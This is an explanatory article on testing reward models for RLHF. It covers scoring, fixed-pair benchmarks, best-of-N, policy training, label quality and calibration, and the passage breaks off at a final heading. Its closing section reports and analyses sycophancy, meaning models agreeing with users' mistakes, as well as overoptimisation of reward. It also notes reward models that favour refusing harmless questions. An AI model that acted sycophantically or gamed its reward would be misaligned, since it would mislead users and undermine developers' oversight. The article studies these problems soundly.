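# Testing reward models on fixed response pairs: what it shows and what it misses

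## Reward models and two ways to test them

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, its score for the response. Better responses should get higher scores. AI developers use reward models to train language models, the programs that write the responses. The language model being trained is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trying things and collecting reward. Training a policy on scores based on people's judgements is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the origins of RLHF to economics, philosophy and optimal control.

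A reward model's score steers training, so errors in the score can end up in the policy. Developers therefore want to test a reward model before they rely on it, and they have two main ways to do so. They can have it score responses collected beforehand, which takes little compute. Or they can train a policy against it and examine the result, which requires a training run for every reward model they want to compare. A procedure called best-of-N falls between the two.

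### Learning a score from comparisons

Nobody knows how to write down a formula for a good answer. Take the question "Why does bread go stale faster in the fridge?" and two invented answers. Answer A explains that the starch in bread recrystallises faster at fridge temperature, and suggests freezing the loaf instead. Answer B says the cause is the dry air in the fridge, which is a common belief and mostly wrong. A person who knows a little about bread can see at once that A is better, but would struggle to say whether it deserves 7.3 points or 8.1. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, says developers collect comparisons instead of scores because comparisons are easier to make and more reliable.

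People cannot compare responses fast enough to train a policy directly. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) describes policies trained on 40,000 prompts, and a training method may need several scored responses to each prompt. A reward model learns from a limited number of human comparisons to predict how others would come out, and then scores as many responses as the training needs.

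Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model by replacing the final layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number. Then they train it on preference pairs, each with a prompt, a response that a rater chose and one that the rater rejected. The rater may be a person or another AI model.

The link between scores and choices comes from a statistical model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) for the score of answer A and r(B) for the score of answer B. The Bradley-Terry model then sets

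P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

which is the logistic function of the difference between the scores. Suppose the reward model gives A 2.1 and B 0.7. The difference is 1.4, exp(−1.4) is about 0.25, and 1 / 1.25 is 0.80. The reward model thus predicts that a rater would choose A about 80% of the time. Equal scores give 50%.

Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The penalty on each pair is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. In this example, the penalty is 0.22 if the rater chose A and 1.62 if the rater chose B. The larger penalty for B leads to a larger adjustment, which raises B's score and lowers A's.

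The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Adding 10 to both, so that A gets 12.1 and B gets 10.7, leaves the prediction at 80%. Zhao concludes that a reward model's zero point is arbitrary for each prompt. A score of 2.1 therefore means nothing by itself, and a bread answer that scores 5 is not necessarily better than a poem that scores 2 on another prompt.

The formula is also a convenient approximation, according to Zhao, since real raters get tired, disagree about values and follow their instructions differently. A single choice doesn't show why the rater made it. Answer A is correct, is longer than B and contains practical advice, so the label "A is better" fits all three explanations equally well. The reward model has to learn from many such pairs what the raters were responding to, and it can get this wrong.

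### What developers do with the score

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N, which improves answers without training the policy. The policy generates N responses to the same prompt, say sixteen, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. This requires generating sixteen responses for each one shown.

Policy gradient methods, most often PPO and GRPO, change the policy itself. The policy writes several responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the training step makes responses above the policy's average more likely and responses below it less likely. If four answers to the bread question score 2.1, 1.0, 0.7 and 0.2, the average is 1.0. The step makes the top answer more likely, by an amount that depends on its lead of 1.1, leaves the second unchanged, and makes the other two less likely. The policy then writes slightly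 different answers, the reward model scores those, and the process repeats, often for hundreds of steps.

Left alone, this loop can drive the policy towards a narrow set of strange responses that happen to score well. Developers therefore subtract a charge for moving away from the starting policy. They measure the distance by KL divergence: the average, over responses that the trained policy writes, of the logarithm of how much more likely each one has become. It is zero if nothing has changed. A coefficient, β, sets the price per unit of distance. Zhao proves that the ideal result of this bargain has a simple form:

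new probability of a response ∝ old probability × exp(score / β)

Suppose A and B were the only possible answers to the bread question, and the starting policy wrote A 25% of the time and B 75%. With β at 1, the trained policy would write A 57% of the time, at a KL divergence of 0.24. With β at 0.2, it would write A more than 99% of the time, at a KL divergence of 1.36. The scores are the same in both cases, but a lower β makes the training follow them more strongly.

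Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, achieves a similar result without the loop. It uses the same formula in reverse: if a trained policy is the old one tilted by the score, then the score can be calculated from the change in a response's probability. Putting this implied score into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a way to train the policy directly on preference pairs. Each step raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with larger changes where the policy has not yet learned the preference. DPO needs no reward model while it runs, but a reward model can supply the pairs it trains on. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, Liu and Wang (2026) had a policy write eight responses to each prompt, then paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one.

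### Three tests, from cheap to expensive

Each way of testing a reward model leaves a different set of things free to change.

| Test | Constant | Varies with the reward model | What the tester measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-pair test | Prompts, responses, labels | The scores | How often the better response gets the higher score |
| Best-of-N | Prompts, policy, pool of sampled responses | The scores and the response they select | Quality of the selected responses |
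| End-to-end evaluation | Prompts, starting policy, usually the training settings | The scores, the policy and every response it goes on to write | Quality of the trained policy's responses |

In a fixed-pair test, answers A and B to the bread question are stored with a label that marks A as better. A reward model passes this item if it scores A above B, whether the scores are 2.1 and 0.7 or 40 and 39. The share of items it passes is its pairwise accuracy. Only the reward model changes between runs, so any difference in the result is due to the reward model. The tester can also change one word of answer A and see how the score changes. The test takes little enough compute to run on many reward models. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than a hundred of them on a benchmark, a standard set of test items, with 1,865 prompts. Most of its items compare one good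 response with three bad ones instead of one.

The responses in such a test are "fixed" because they are stored beforehand and the reward model's scores have no influence on which ones are in the file. They can come from any source. Malik and colleagues collected theirs from 20 different language models, along with some that people wrote. The responses would still be fixed if they all came from the policy that a developer was about to train.

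A second source of confusion is that some reward models are themselves language models that reason in words before they give a score or a verdict, and this new text is easy to mistake for a new response. Liu and Wang's reward model, ReVeR, is an example. One of their test prompts asks for advice on choosing a college and requires the letter p to appear at least 15 times. It appears 16 times in the first of the two stored responses and 13 times in the second. ReVeR writes a list of criteria from the prompt alone, assesses each response separately, and runs a short program to count the letters. It gives the first response 3.10 and the second 2.00, where the whole number is how many strict requirements the response meets and the decimals grade its quality. This is still a fixed-pair test, because ReVeR writes new reasoning but the two responses stay the same.

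The written reasoning does make the score less steady, since the same judge may reason differently about the same response from one run to the next. Liu and Wang had one version of ReVeR judge every response five times and averaged the scores. Its mean accuracy over eleven sets of test pairs rose from 68.1% to 73.5%, with no change to the reward model or the responses.

#### Choosing among the policy's own samples

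In a best-of-16 test on the bread question, the policy writes sixteen answers. Perhaps ten give dry air as the cause, four explain the starch correctly and two are off topic. The reward model picks one, and some independent measure grades it. The candidates come from the policy the developer cares about and include the mistakes it tends to make, whereas a fixed-pair test uses pairs that a benchmark's designer thought instructive.

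Best-of-N also depends on whether the top-ranked answer is good, which pairwise accuracy doesn't measure directly. Sixteen answers make 120 pairs. If a reward model always puts fifteen of the answers in the right order but ranks the worst one first, it gets 105 pairs right, an accuracy of 87.5%, yet the user always receives the worst answer. A fixed-pair test measures ordering across the whole range of quality, so a model can do well on it despite giving a bad response the highest score.

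Liu and Wang sampled sixteen responses per prompt from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a policy they did not train, on a benchmark of instructions that a program can check. The floor for this test is the score of a single sample. The ceiling is the score when the benchmark's own checker chooses among the sixteen, which was 14.6 points higher. Choosing with ReVeR gained 9.8 points over a single sample, about two thirds of the possible gain.

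Best-of-N still takes fairly little compute because the samples need to be generated only once. Malik and colleagues generated sixteen responses per prompt from one policy and had 113 reward models rank the same sixteen. In this respect best-of-N is still close to a fixed-pair test, because the reward model can only select from the existing responses. If none of the sixteen answers about bread mentions starch, no reward model can select one that does.

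#### Training a policy and looking at the result

End-to-end evaluation removes that limit. The developer trains the policy on thousands of prompts, using the reward model's scores to change which responses it writes, and then asks it the bread question. Training against one reward model may produce a policy that explains starch in two sentences, while training against another may produce one that gives a page of confident storage tips under six headings. Nobody would have thought to put that second answer in a benchmark, and the original policy would almost never have written it.

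Cost limits how often researchers can train policies to test reward models. Malik and colleagues ran best-of-N with 113 reward models, but trained policies with PPO for only 17. The comparison also has to isolate the effect of the reward model. *EnGRICH* (2026) describes a design in which four training runs share the same prompts, starting policy, settings and amount of generated text, and differ only in the reward model, which stays fixed during training. The graders of the finished policies are independent of all four reward models. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) uses a very small policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, so that good results are more likely to reflect the reward model than the policy's own ability. However, a reward model that can teach a weak policy may improve a strong one very little.

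Identical settings are not always a fair comparison, either. In the formula for the trained policy, doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, so two reward models that rank all responses identically can change a policy by very different amounts. Pairwise accuracy and best-of-N can't detect this difference because they depend only on the order of the scores. Malik and colleagues tried a range of training settings and reported the best intermediate version of each policy. This gives each reward model a better chance to perform well, but the amount of tuning can then influence the result.

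Which reward model looks better can also depend on when the policies trained against them are measured. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* compares policies trained against two judges that reason before giving a verdict, one trained as a reward model and the other an off-the-shelf model without that training. It reports the policies' quality as an Elo rating, as used in chess. The policy with the trained judge reached the higher peak, 803, but had dropped to 501 by step 460, when the policy with the off-the-shelf judge stood at 542. The drop may be a case of overoptimisation, in which a policy's score keeps rising while its real quality falls.

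## How a fixed-pair test is built and scored

Before the bread question can test a reward model, someone has to choose it as a prompt, obtain answers A and B, and decide that A is better. Most of the mistakes that spoil a fixed-pair test happen during these steps. Scoring the answers afterwards is easier.

### Prompts, responses and a verdict

The prompts determine what a test covers. Many benchmark builders have reused prompts from existing evaluations of language models. Developers may later use those same evaluations to check whether a reward model with a high benchmark score produces a good trained policy, and the shared prompts can make the two results agree more than they should. For RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues took about 70% of the prompts from unpublished questions that people had asked chatbots. They also compared the whole set with twenty widely used evaluations and found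 no overlap.

Most of the responses come from language models, and the choice of models can bias the scores. Malik and colleagues collected responses to 977 prompts from eight language models and had many reward models rank them. Reward models built from Llama ranked Llama's responses slightly higher than other reward models did, and those built from Qwen and Tulu likewise favored Qwen's and Tulu's responses. A benchmark whose good answers all came from Llama would therefore give Llama-based reward models a small unearned advantage. Using responses from many models reduces this risk.

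The builder then needs a verdict on each pair, and paying people to judge thousands of pairs is expensive. In *RMB*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 instead. They collected responses from 14 language models to prompts from real users. For each prompt, GPT-4 wrote five features of a good response, then used them to rate every response on a five-point scale. The researchers paired responses to the same prompt that had different ratings, and dropped pairs with a gap of 2.5 points or more because those would be too easy. This gave them more than 18,000 pairs.

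### From two scores to an accuracy

Call the better response in a pair "chosen" and the worse one "rejected", and write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. The margin is

margin = r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)

and the reward model wins the pair if the margin is above zero. Its pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs it wins. If four pairs have margins of 1.4, 0.2, 5.0 and −0.3, the accuracy is 75%. It would still be 75% if the last margin were −30.

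Since only the sign of the margin counts, many changes to the scores make no difference to the accuracy. Replace every score with

a · r(x, y) + b(x)

where a is any positive number and b(x) is any amount that depends on the prompt alone. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so b(x) cancels and the new margin is a times the old one. Its sign stays the same. More generally, any change that keeps the order of the responses to each prompt keeps the accuracy.

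The margin is less stable. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change it, but rescaling the scores does. The bread answers score 2.1 and 0.7, and their margin of 1.4 gave A an 80% chance of winning. Dividing both scores by ten lowers that chance to 53%, and multiplying them by ten raises it above 99.999%. All three versions of the reward model have the same pairwise accuracy.

### Reading a scalar model, a judge and a DPO model

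An ordinary reward model is the simplest case. It scores each response separately and gives a response the same score every time, so the tester only has to compare the two scores.

A judge is a language model that reads the responses and writes a verdict, which may depend on their order. A judge that always picks the first response would score 100% on a file that lists the better response first in every pair, and about 50% on a shuffled file. If the tester shows this judge each pair in both orders, its two verdicts will always conflict, which reveals the fault. *VERA* (Xu, Razak and colleagues, 2026) scored two of its test sets this way, using the verdicts from both orders. With four responses, the tester can rotate them until each one has appeared in every position.

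The tester can also ask a judge to rate each response alone, which removes the order effect but produces ties. Malik and colleagues tried both methods, asking the judge either to pick the best of four responses or to rate each one from 1 to 10. Judges often gave several responses the same rating, so when the right response tied for the top, the researchers divided one point by the number of tied responses. For each judge, they reported the better of the two methods' results. *RM-OPD* (2026) uses a third method, which splits a four-response item into three pairs and requires the judge to choose correctly in all three. Because a judge's score on a benchmark depends partly on the method, two published scores for the same judge may not be comparable.

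How a test scores ties can be enough to change the ranking of models. *IsoVRBench* (2026), a test of reward models for video, reports results both with ties left out and with ties counted as errors. VisionReward gave no preference on 21% of pairs and was right on 71.3% of the rest. It drops from second to seventh when ties count as errors, while PickScore, which never tied, rises from fifth to second.

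Judges also vary from run to run, which is why Liu and Wang gained more than five points by averaging five judgements of each response. Averaging helped too in *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026), where the reward model draws each response's score at random from a distribution it has learned for that response. One version got 56.5% on RewardBench 2 with a single draw and 65.6% with the average of 32 draws. A tester should therefore report how many runs went into a judge's score.

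A model trained with DPO has only the score that its probabilities imply. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, give the formula for this implicit reward:

r(x, y) = β · log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β · log Z(x)

Here π is the trained model and π_ref is the reference model from which training began. Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so, like b(x) above, it cancels within a pair. β is a positive constant that only rescales the reward. The trained model therefore gets a pair right if the log-probability ratio, log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x), is higher for the chosen response.

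Suppose the reference model gives answer A a log-probability of −65.5 and the trained model gives it −62.0, a log-ratio of 3.5. For the shorter answer B, the log-probabilities are −41.2 and −40.0, a log-ratio of 1.2. The trained model would still write B far more often than A, but A wins because the implicit reward measures the change from the reference model, and DPO raised A's probability by a larger factor. The calculation requires the reference model, so a DPO model can't be scored this way if its developer never released its starting point.

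### RewardBench, the first widely used version

Before 2024, developers mostly tested reward models on leftover pairs from their training data. Lambert and colleagues built RewardBench to replace this practice with pairs where one response is better for a reason that someone can check, such as a bug or a wrong fact. They released 2,985 pairs in four sections:

- Chat has 358 pairs, mostly from strong and weak chatbots answering the same prompts.
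- Chat Hard has 456. Many of the rejected responses are well written but answer a slightly different question.
- Safety has 740, which cover dangerous requests that a model should refuse and harmless ones that only sound dangerous.
- Reasoning has 1,431, made up of maths solutions and of computer code with and without a bug.

A fifth section, Prior Sets, reuses about 17,000 pairs from older preference datasets. The final score averages the five section scores, with Prior Sets at half weight because its labels are noisy. Random guessing scores 50% on average.

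The best open model in the 2024 paper scored 89.0. It reached 96.9% on Chat but only 76.8% on Chat Hard, where some reward models did worse than guessing. Starling-RM-34B chose the correct response in 91% of one set of ordinary comparisons in Chat Hard, but in only 31% of a set whose rejected responses answered a similar but different question. Guessing would get about 50%, so a result this low shows that the model was systematically giving higher scores to polished answers to the wrong question.

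DPO models had a different weakness, the pairs in Prior Sets. The best ordinary reward models won 71% to 75% of these pairs, while the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 2 model, trained with DPO, won 53%.

### RewardBench 2 and its six domains

By 2025 the best models were ranking more than 90% of RewardBench's pairs correctly, which left little room to tell them apart. Malik and colleagues made RewardBench 2 harder by writing or collecting new items and, in five of the six domains, putting one right response against three wrong ones. On these items, a reward model passes only if it scores the right response highest, so guessing gives 25%.

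The table shows scores by domain for the two models that led the original results, Gemini 2.5 Flash (tested as a judge) and QRM-Gemma-2-27B (a reward model).

| Domain | Prompts | How the builders knew which response was right | Gemini 2.5 Flash | QRM-Gemma-2-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two AI judges had to agree | 65.7 | 78.5 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | A program checked a rule, such as avoiding the letter u | 55.3 | 37.2 |
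| Math | 183 | Majority vote over many sampled answers, then a manual check of every item | 81.1 | 69.9 |
| Safety | 450 | An AI judge applied written rubrics, and people checked half the items | 90.9 | 95.8 |
| Focus | 495 | Wrong responses answered a subtly altered prompt | 86.7 | 95.4 |
| Ties | 102 | People wrote the items with AI help and checked them | 83.4 | 83.2 |
| Average of domains | 1,865 | | 77.2 | 76.7 |

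The averages are half a point apart, but the judge leads by 18 points on precise instructions and trails by 13 on factuality. The domain scores are more useful to a developer who cares mainly about one of these. The average also gives each domain equal weight, so one Ties prompt counts for almost five times as much as one Focus prompt.

Ties is the only domain where more than the order of the scores matters. Its questions, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", have several right answers. A reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong should be larger than the spread among the right ones. Scores of 3.0 for red, 2.6 for green and 1.0 for brown meet both conditions. If red got 6.0 instead, the order would still be correct, but the second condition would fail because the model scores red 3.4 above green, an equally good answer, and green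 only 1.6 above brown.

Scores have since risen. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), an 8-billion-parameter reward model built on Llama 3.1 reached 86.5 on RewardBench 2. Published comparisons can lag behind such results. A table that Wang and colleagues published in September 2026 omits this model, and its top score is 78.2, from a model of the same size and family built on Qwen3.

#### Why scores fell by about 20 points

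Malik and colleagues found that models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench. Part of that drop comes from the move from two responses per item to four, which lowers the score for random guessing from 50% to 25%. A reward model that ranks 90% of separate pairs correctly would pass 73% of four-response items if its errors were independent (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.73). Errors within an item probably cluster, because all three comparisons use the same right response, so the loss from the format should be somewhat smaller than 17 points.

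The items are harder as well. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that an older reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 92.5 on RewardBench and 73.1 on RewardBench 2. Those scores are 85% and 64% of the way from guessing to a perfect score. A third possible cause is that some outside developers had, in effect, tuned their models to the older test. Malik and colleagues suspect this because scores on the two benchmarks agreed better for reward models they trained themselves than for models from outside.

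The gap between RewardBench and RewardBench 2 scores is smaller for the strongest models. The model that scored 86.5 on RewardBench 2 scored 97.8 on RewardBench, a gap of 11 points. The gap is 24 points for the smallest model in the same family.

### How much of a score is luck

A benchmark is a sample of all the pairs its builders could have written, and another sample would give a slightly different accuracy. If the pairs are independent, the standard error of an accuracy p measured on N pairs is

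√( p(1 − p) / N )

At 75% accuracy, the standard error is 4.3 points with 100 pairs and 0.8 points with 2,985. The usual 95% interval extends about two standard errors on each side, so the true accuracy could be anywhere from 67% to 83% with 100 pairs, and from 73% to 77% with 2,985.

Most people also quote scores for subsets of a test, which are much smaller than the whole. One RewardBench subset of hand-written trick questions has 46 pairs, so the best model's score of 70% has a standard error of nearly 7 points. Some pairs may also not be independent. RewardBench's 984 code pairs are 164 problems in six programming languages, so a reward model that misjudges a problem in Python may well misjudge it in Java.

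The same calculation, done for each domain, gives QRM-Gemma-2-27B's average score on RewardBench 2 a standard error of about 1.1 points, most of it from the three smallest domains. The top five entries in the original results range from 76.1 to 77.2, so a developer can learn very little from their order.

Comparing two reward models on the same pairs is more precise than this suggests, because only the pairs where they disagree affect the difference. Suppose two models disagree on 300 of RewardBench's 2,985 pairs, and the first is right on 180 of them. It leads by 2.0 points with a standard error of 0.6 points, so the lead is very unlikely to be due to chance. Treating the two accuracies as separate samples would give a standard error of 1.1 points and leave it unclear whether the lead was real. The paired calculation requires each model's result on every pair, which a leaderboard of averages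 doesn't provide.

### What the label means

A larger benchmark reduces sampling error but not the error caused by wrong labels. If a tenth of the labels were reversed at random, a perfect reward model would score 90%, and one with a true accuracy of 85% would score 78%. What counts as a wrong label depends on where the labels came from.

#### Human votes

Human votes are the right labels if the aim is to predict people's choices. Because people disagree, though, votes limit the score a model can reach. Lambert and colleagues put this limit at 60% to 70% for older preference datasets. In a dataset where several people judged each pair, Wang and colleagues found that at least two of them took opposite sides on 46% of the pairs.

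Voters can also share a mistake. Because the dry-air explanation is so common, a vote on the bread question might well go to answer B. A reward model that scored the starch explanation higher would then be marked wrong. A reward model can also be marked right without judging the content, by favoring other things that attract voters, such as length or a confident tone.

Even carefully built labels do not match people's judgement very closely. Zhou and colleagues had three annotators judge a sample of pairs again, and they agreed with RewardBench's labels on 74.8% of the helpfulness pairs, 72.4% of those from Chat Hard and 89.1% of those about safety. The labels that Zhou and colleagues produced with GPT-4 matched people's judgements on 75.4% of the helpfulness pairs and 78.0% of the harmlessness pairs. So a reward model that scores 95% on such items agrees with the labels more often than people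 do. The annotators may have missed subtle errors that the benchmark's builders knew about, or some labels may be arbitrary, and agreement rates alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

#### Verified correctness

When a unit test or a known answer determines which response is correct, the label doesn't depend on taste. A reward model can still choose the correct response without checking the answer if right and wrong responses differ in some other way. RewardBench's maths pairs set a reference solution written by a person against a faulty one written by a language model, so a reward model that recognised human writing could choose correctly without following the algebra. *RM-Bench* (2024) avoids this by taking both responses from the same language model. It also includes versions of each response in different styles, so that a tester can see whether presentation changes the result.

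Checking a single property can leave it unclear which response is better. In the instruction-following items of RewardBench 2, for example, a program can check whether a response avoids the letter u but not whether the response is any good, and a poor answer without a u isn't clearly better than an excellent one with it. To keep quality similar, Malik and colleagues took all four responses to a prompt from the same language model. They also removed rules so strict that they ruined the writing.

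Labels described as "verified" have sometimes been checked by an AI model. For the Factuality items, GPT-4o sorted responses into accurate and inaccurate, then Claude 3.7 Sonnet picked the most accurate of each four, and the researchers discarded the roughly 30% of items where the two disagreed. When GPT-4o was later tested as a judge, it passed only 56.8% of these items, much lower than one would expect from a model that had helped produce the labels. Either its judgments depend heavily on how it is prompted, or the labels are less certain than the double check suggests.

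#### Responses spoiled on purpose

Builders can also create the worse response themselves. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes the chat section of RM-Bench, where the rejected response is the chosen one with factual errors inserted. The label is then almost certainly right, but inserted errors may be easier to notice than the errors a policy makes, and a reward model can learn to detect signs of the editing. Malik and colleagues tested this while building the Factuality items, which were hardest when every wrong response was a natural mistake and easier when some came from a language model told to insert subtle errors. They kept a mixture because natural mistakes alone gave them too few items.

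Choosing which response to make worse can also create a shortcut. In RewardBench's safety section, the correct response is a refusal in 490 of the 740 pairs and a helpful reply to a harmless question in the other 250. A reward model that always scored refusals higher would get 66%, and one that never did would get 34%. Lambert and colleagues found real models close to both patterns. UltraRM-13b got 95% of the pairs with harmless questions right but only 18% of those with dangerous requests, while Qwen1.5-14B-Chat got 42% of the harmless pairs and 93% of the dangerous ones. These patterns are visible only in the separate results, not in the section average.

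RewardBench 2 tests this less well. Each of its safety items combines one response that rightly refuses, fully or in part, with three that comply. A reward model that prefers refusals regardless of the request should therefore do very well, so the high scores in that domain are weak evidence of whether a model would also penalize a helpful answer to a harmless question.

### Calibration, a second thing to measure

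Calibration measures whether a reward model's predicted probabilities match how often its predictions are right, which accuracy doesn't measure. When a well-calibrated model gives a response an 80% chance of being preferred, that response is preferred about 80% of the time. The usual summary is the expected calibration error. To compute it, the tester groups predictions by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. For example, if a reward model is 90% confident on 100 pairs and right on 75, and 60% confident on another 100 and right on 58, the gaps are 15 and 2 points, so the error is 8.5 points.

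If the file always lists the chosen response first, the correct answer is always "the first response is better," and a reward model can look calibrated only by predicting that with 100% probability on every pair. *RewardUQ* (2026) therefore includes each pair a second time with the responses swapped and the label reversed.

Unlike accuracy, calibration depends on the scale of the scores. Multiplying them all by ten keeps every win and loss but pushes the predicted probabilities towards 0% and 100%. A tester can remove this effect by first fitting a formula that converts margins into probabilities. *WildReward* (2026) fitted such a formula on half of a set of RM-Bench pairs and measured an error of 2.76% on the other half. It also found that accuracy rose with the margin. This shows that the size of the margin carries information, but not that the raw scores were on a sensible scale.

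More accurate reward models tend to be better calibrated. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) compares three 32-billion-parameter models on RewardBench. The model with 69.6% accuracy had a calibration error of 26.7%, the one with 81.0% accuracy had an error of 10.6%, and the one with 90.9% accuracy had an error of 5.2%.

Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) examined the same relation on RewardBench 2 in *Calibrated Preference Learning*. For sets of four responses, they used an extension of the Bradley-Terry formula in which each response's chance of being the best is exp(score) divided by the sum of exp(score) over all four. Scores of 2.1, 0.7, 0.3 and −0.5 give the first response a 67% chance. They left out the Ties subset, which has no single best answer. Better-calibrated reward models on the leaderboard tended to be more accurate. The link was strongest for Focus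 and Safety and weakest for Math and precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that a response can be slightly off topic, so confidence can vary gradually with its quality, whereas one small slip makes a maths answer wrong. They did not test whether poor calibration harms a policy trained on the scores.

Asking a judge how confident it is works less well. Xu and colleagues tested judges with 8 and 14 billion parameters and found that the confidence the judges stated did little to separate right verdicts from wrong ones. The probability a judge assigned to its verdict was more useful on some tasks than on others. A signal computed from the judge's internal activations did better than both.

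A developer with a usable measure of a reward model's confidence can set doubtful cases aside. Wang and colleagues ranked their reward model's decisions on the helpfulness pairs of *RMB* by how much its sampled scores for the two responses overlapped. Its accuracy was 80.8% on all the pairs and 88.1% after they dropped the 30% with the most overlap.

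## What a preference between two fixed responses shows: the case of sycophancy

Besides measuring a reward model's accuracy, a tester can use fixed responses to check whether it gives higher scores to a particular behaviour. Suppose a user writes, "I think bread goes stale faster in the fridge because the air in there is dry. Is that right?" One fixed response agrees, and the other corrects the user and explains the role of starch. A reward model that scores the agreeing response higher is rewarding sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear even when it is wrong. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because the update made it sycophantic.

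### Separating a bad reward from bad training

Suppose a developer trains a policy, asks it the same question, and gets a reply that agrees with the dry-air theory. The reward model may have scored such replies highly, or it may have scored them low and training failed to steer the policy towards anything better. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) points out that nobody can tell these two explanations apart by looking at the trained policy. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) makes the same point and recommends evaluating the learned reward directly. The result also depends on the training algorithm, computing power and many other settings, and according to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) it isn't clear which matter most.

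The main argument for scoring stored responses is that it involves no policy training, so a fault in that training can't affect the result. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), researchers trained a reward model on 52,326 preference pairs from control tasks, such as scratching an itch. The model ranked new pairs about as well as the ones it had learned from, yet a policy trained on it did very badly by the true reward. The researchers then used the learned reward to compare this policy's behaviour with that of a policy trained on the true reward. The bad policy consistently scored higher, so the policy training had worked and the learned reward was at fault. If the good policy had scored higher, the likely fault would have been in the policy training, because it had failed to find behaviour that the learned reward rated as better.

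Sycophancy in language models can also come from stages of training that use no reward model. One is supervised fine-tuning, which usually comes before preference training and teaches a model to imitate example responses. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured sycophancy after each stage in three families of open models. On one of its tests, supervised fine-tuning added 8.0 points to the sycophancy rate of OLMo 3, DPO added only 2.2, and the last stage, reinforcement learning on answers that can be checked, added 11.7. But *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the rate for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 more than doubled during DPO.

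Part of the disagreement may come from how sycophancy is measured. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) argues that counting how often a model changes its answer conflates how far the user's claim moves the model with how firmly the model initially held its answer. Post-training changes that initial firmness far more than it changes the effect of the user's claim. A fixed-pair test avoids this problem, but it can only show whether a reward model would encourage sycophancy, not where an existing policy's sycophancy came from.

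### From a score difference to a training incentive

The argument from a fixed pair to a prediction about training has three steps:

1. The reward model scores behaviour X above behaviour Y.
2. Training makes higher-scoring responses more likely.
3. Therefore training will push the policy towards X.

The conclusion can fail even when the first two statements are true. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when it holds. They start from the formula for the ideal trained policy, which multiplies the old probability of each response by exp(score / β). Let p be the probability that the starting policy agrees with the user's mistake. After training,

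probability of agreeing = p · M_agree / (p · M_agree + (1 − p) · M_correct)

where M_agree is the average of exp(score / β) over the agreeing replies that the starting policy writes, and M_correct is the same average over its correcting replies. Agreement becomes more common if M_agree is larger than M_correct. When training is light, meaning that β is high, this amounts to comparing the average scores of the two kinds of reply.

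#### The policy has to be able to write it

Suppose every agreeing reply scores 2.0, every correcting reply scores 1.0, and β is 1. A policy that agreed half the time before training will agree 73% of the time afterwards. One that agreed 1% of the time will agree only 2.7% of the time, and one that never agreed will still never agree. A policy that reliably corrects errors about bread may therefore change very little in training, while the same reward model makes a less reliable policy agree much more often.

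Stronger training weakens this protection. With β at 0.2, the policy that started at 1% ends up agreeing 60% of the time.

#### Other replies may score higher still

A policy can write many replies besides the two in a stored pair. Suppose it can give three kinds of answer to the bread user:

| Reply | Score | Share before training | Share after, β = 1 | Share after, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
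| Agrees that dry air is the cause | 2.0 | 40% | 47% | 3% |
| Says "I don't think so" and stops | 1.0 | 50% | 21% | under 1% |
| Corrects the user and explains about starch | 3.0 | 10% | 32% | 97% |

A tester who had stored only the first two replies would see that agreement scores higher and predict a more sycophantic policy. This prediction is right for light training but badly wrong for stronger training, because the policy comes to give mostly full corrections. In policy gradient training, the policy's average score starts at 1.6, so agreement, which scores 2.0, becomes more common at first. As full corrections become more common, the average rises above 2.0, and each further step makes agreement rarer. Shapira and colleagues use a similar construction to prove that the direction of the change can reverse as training gets stronger.

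Counting wins can also mislead. Suppose a tester samples ten pairs from the policy, and the agreeing reply wins nine by 0.4 and loses the tenth by 3.9. Its win rate is 90%, but its average margin is slightly below zero, so light training would make agreement a little less common.

#### The two replies should differ in little else

If the agreeing reply is also longer or warmer than the correction, it might score higher for reasons unrelated to the agreement. These features are hard to separate in practice. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) studied replies that told people they were in the wrong in a personal conflict they had described. Although all the replies disagreed with the user, those that scored higher on common measures of social sycophancy also tended to score higher on receptiveness, with a correlation of 0.64. Receptiveness is a way of engaging with someone's view without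 giving in to it. A reward model that gives high scores to "sycophantic" replies may therefore be partly rewarding receptiveness. One way to deal with this is to edit a single feature of a response.

#### A test of the whole argument

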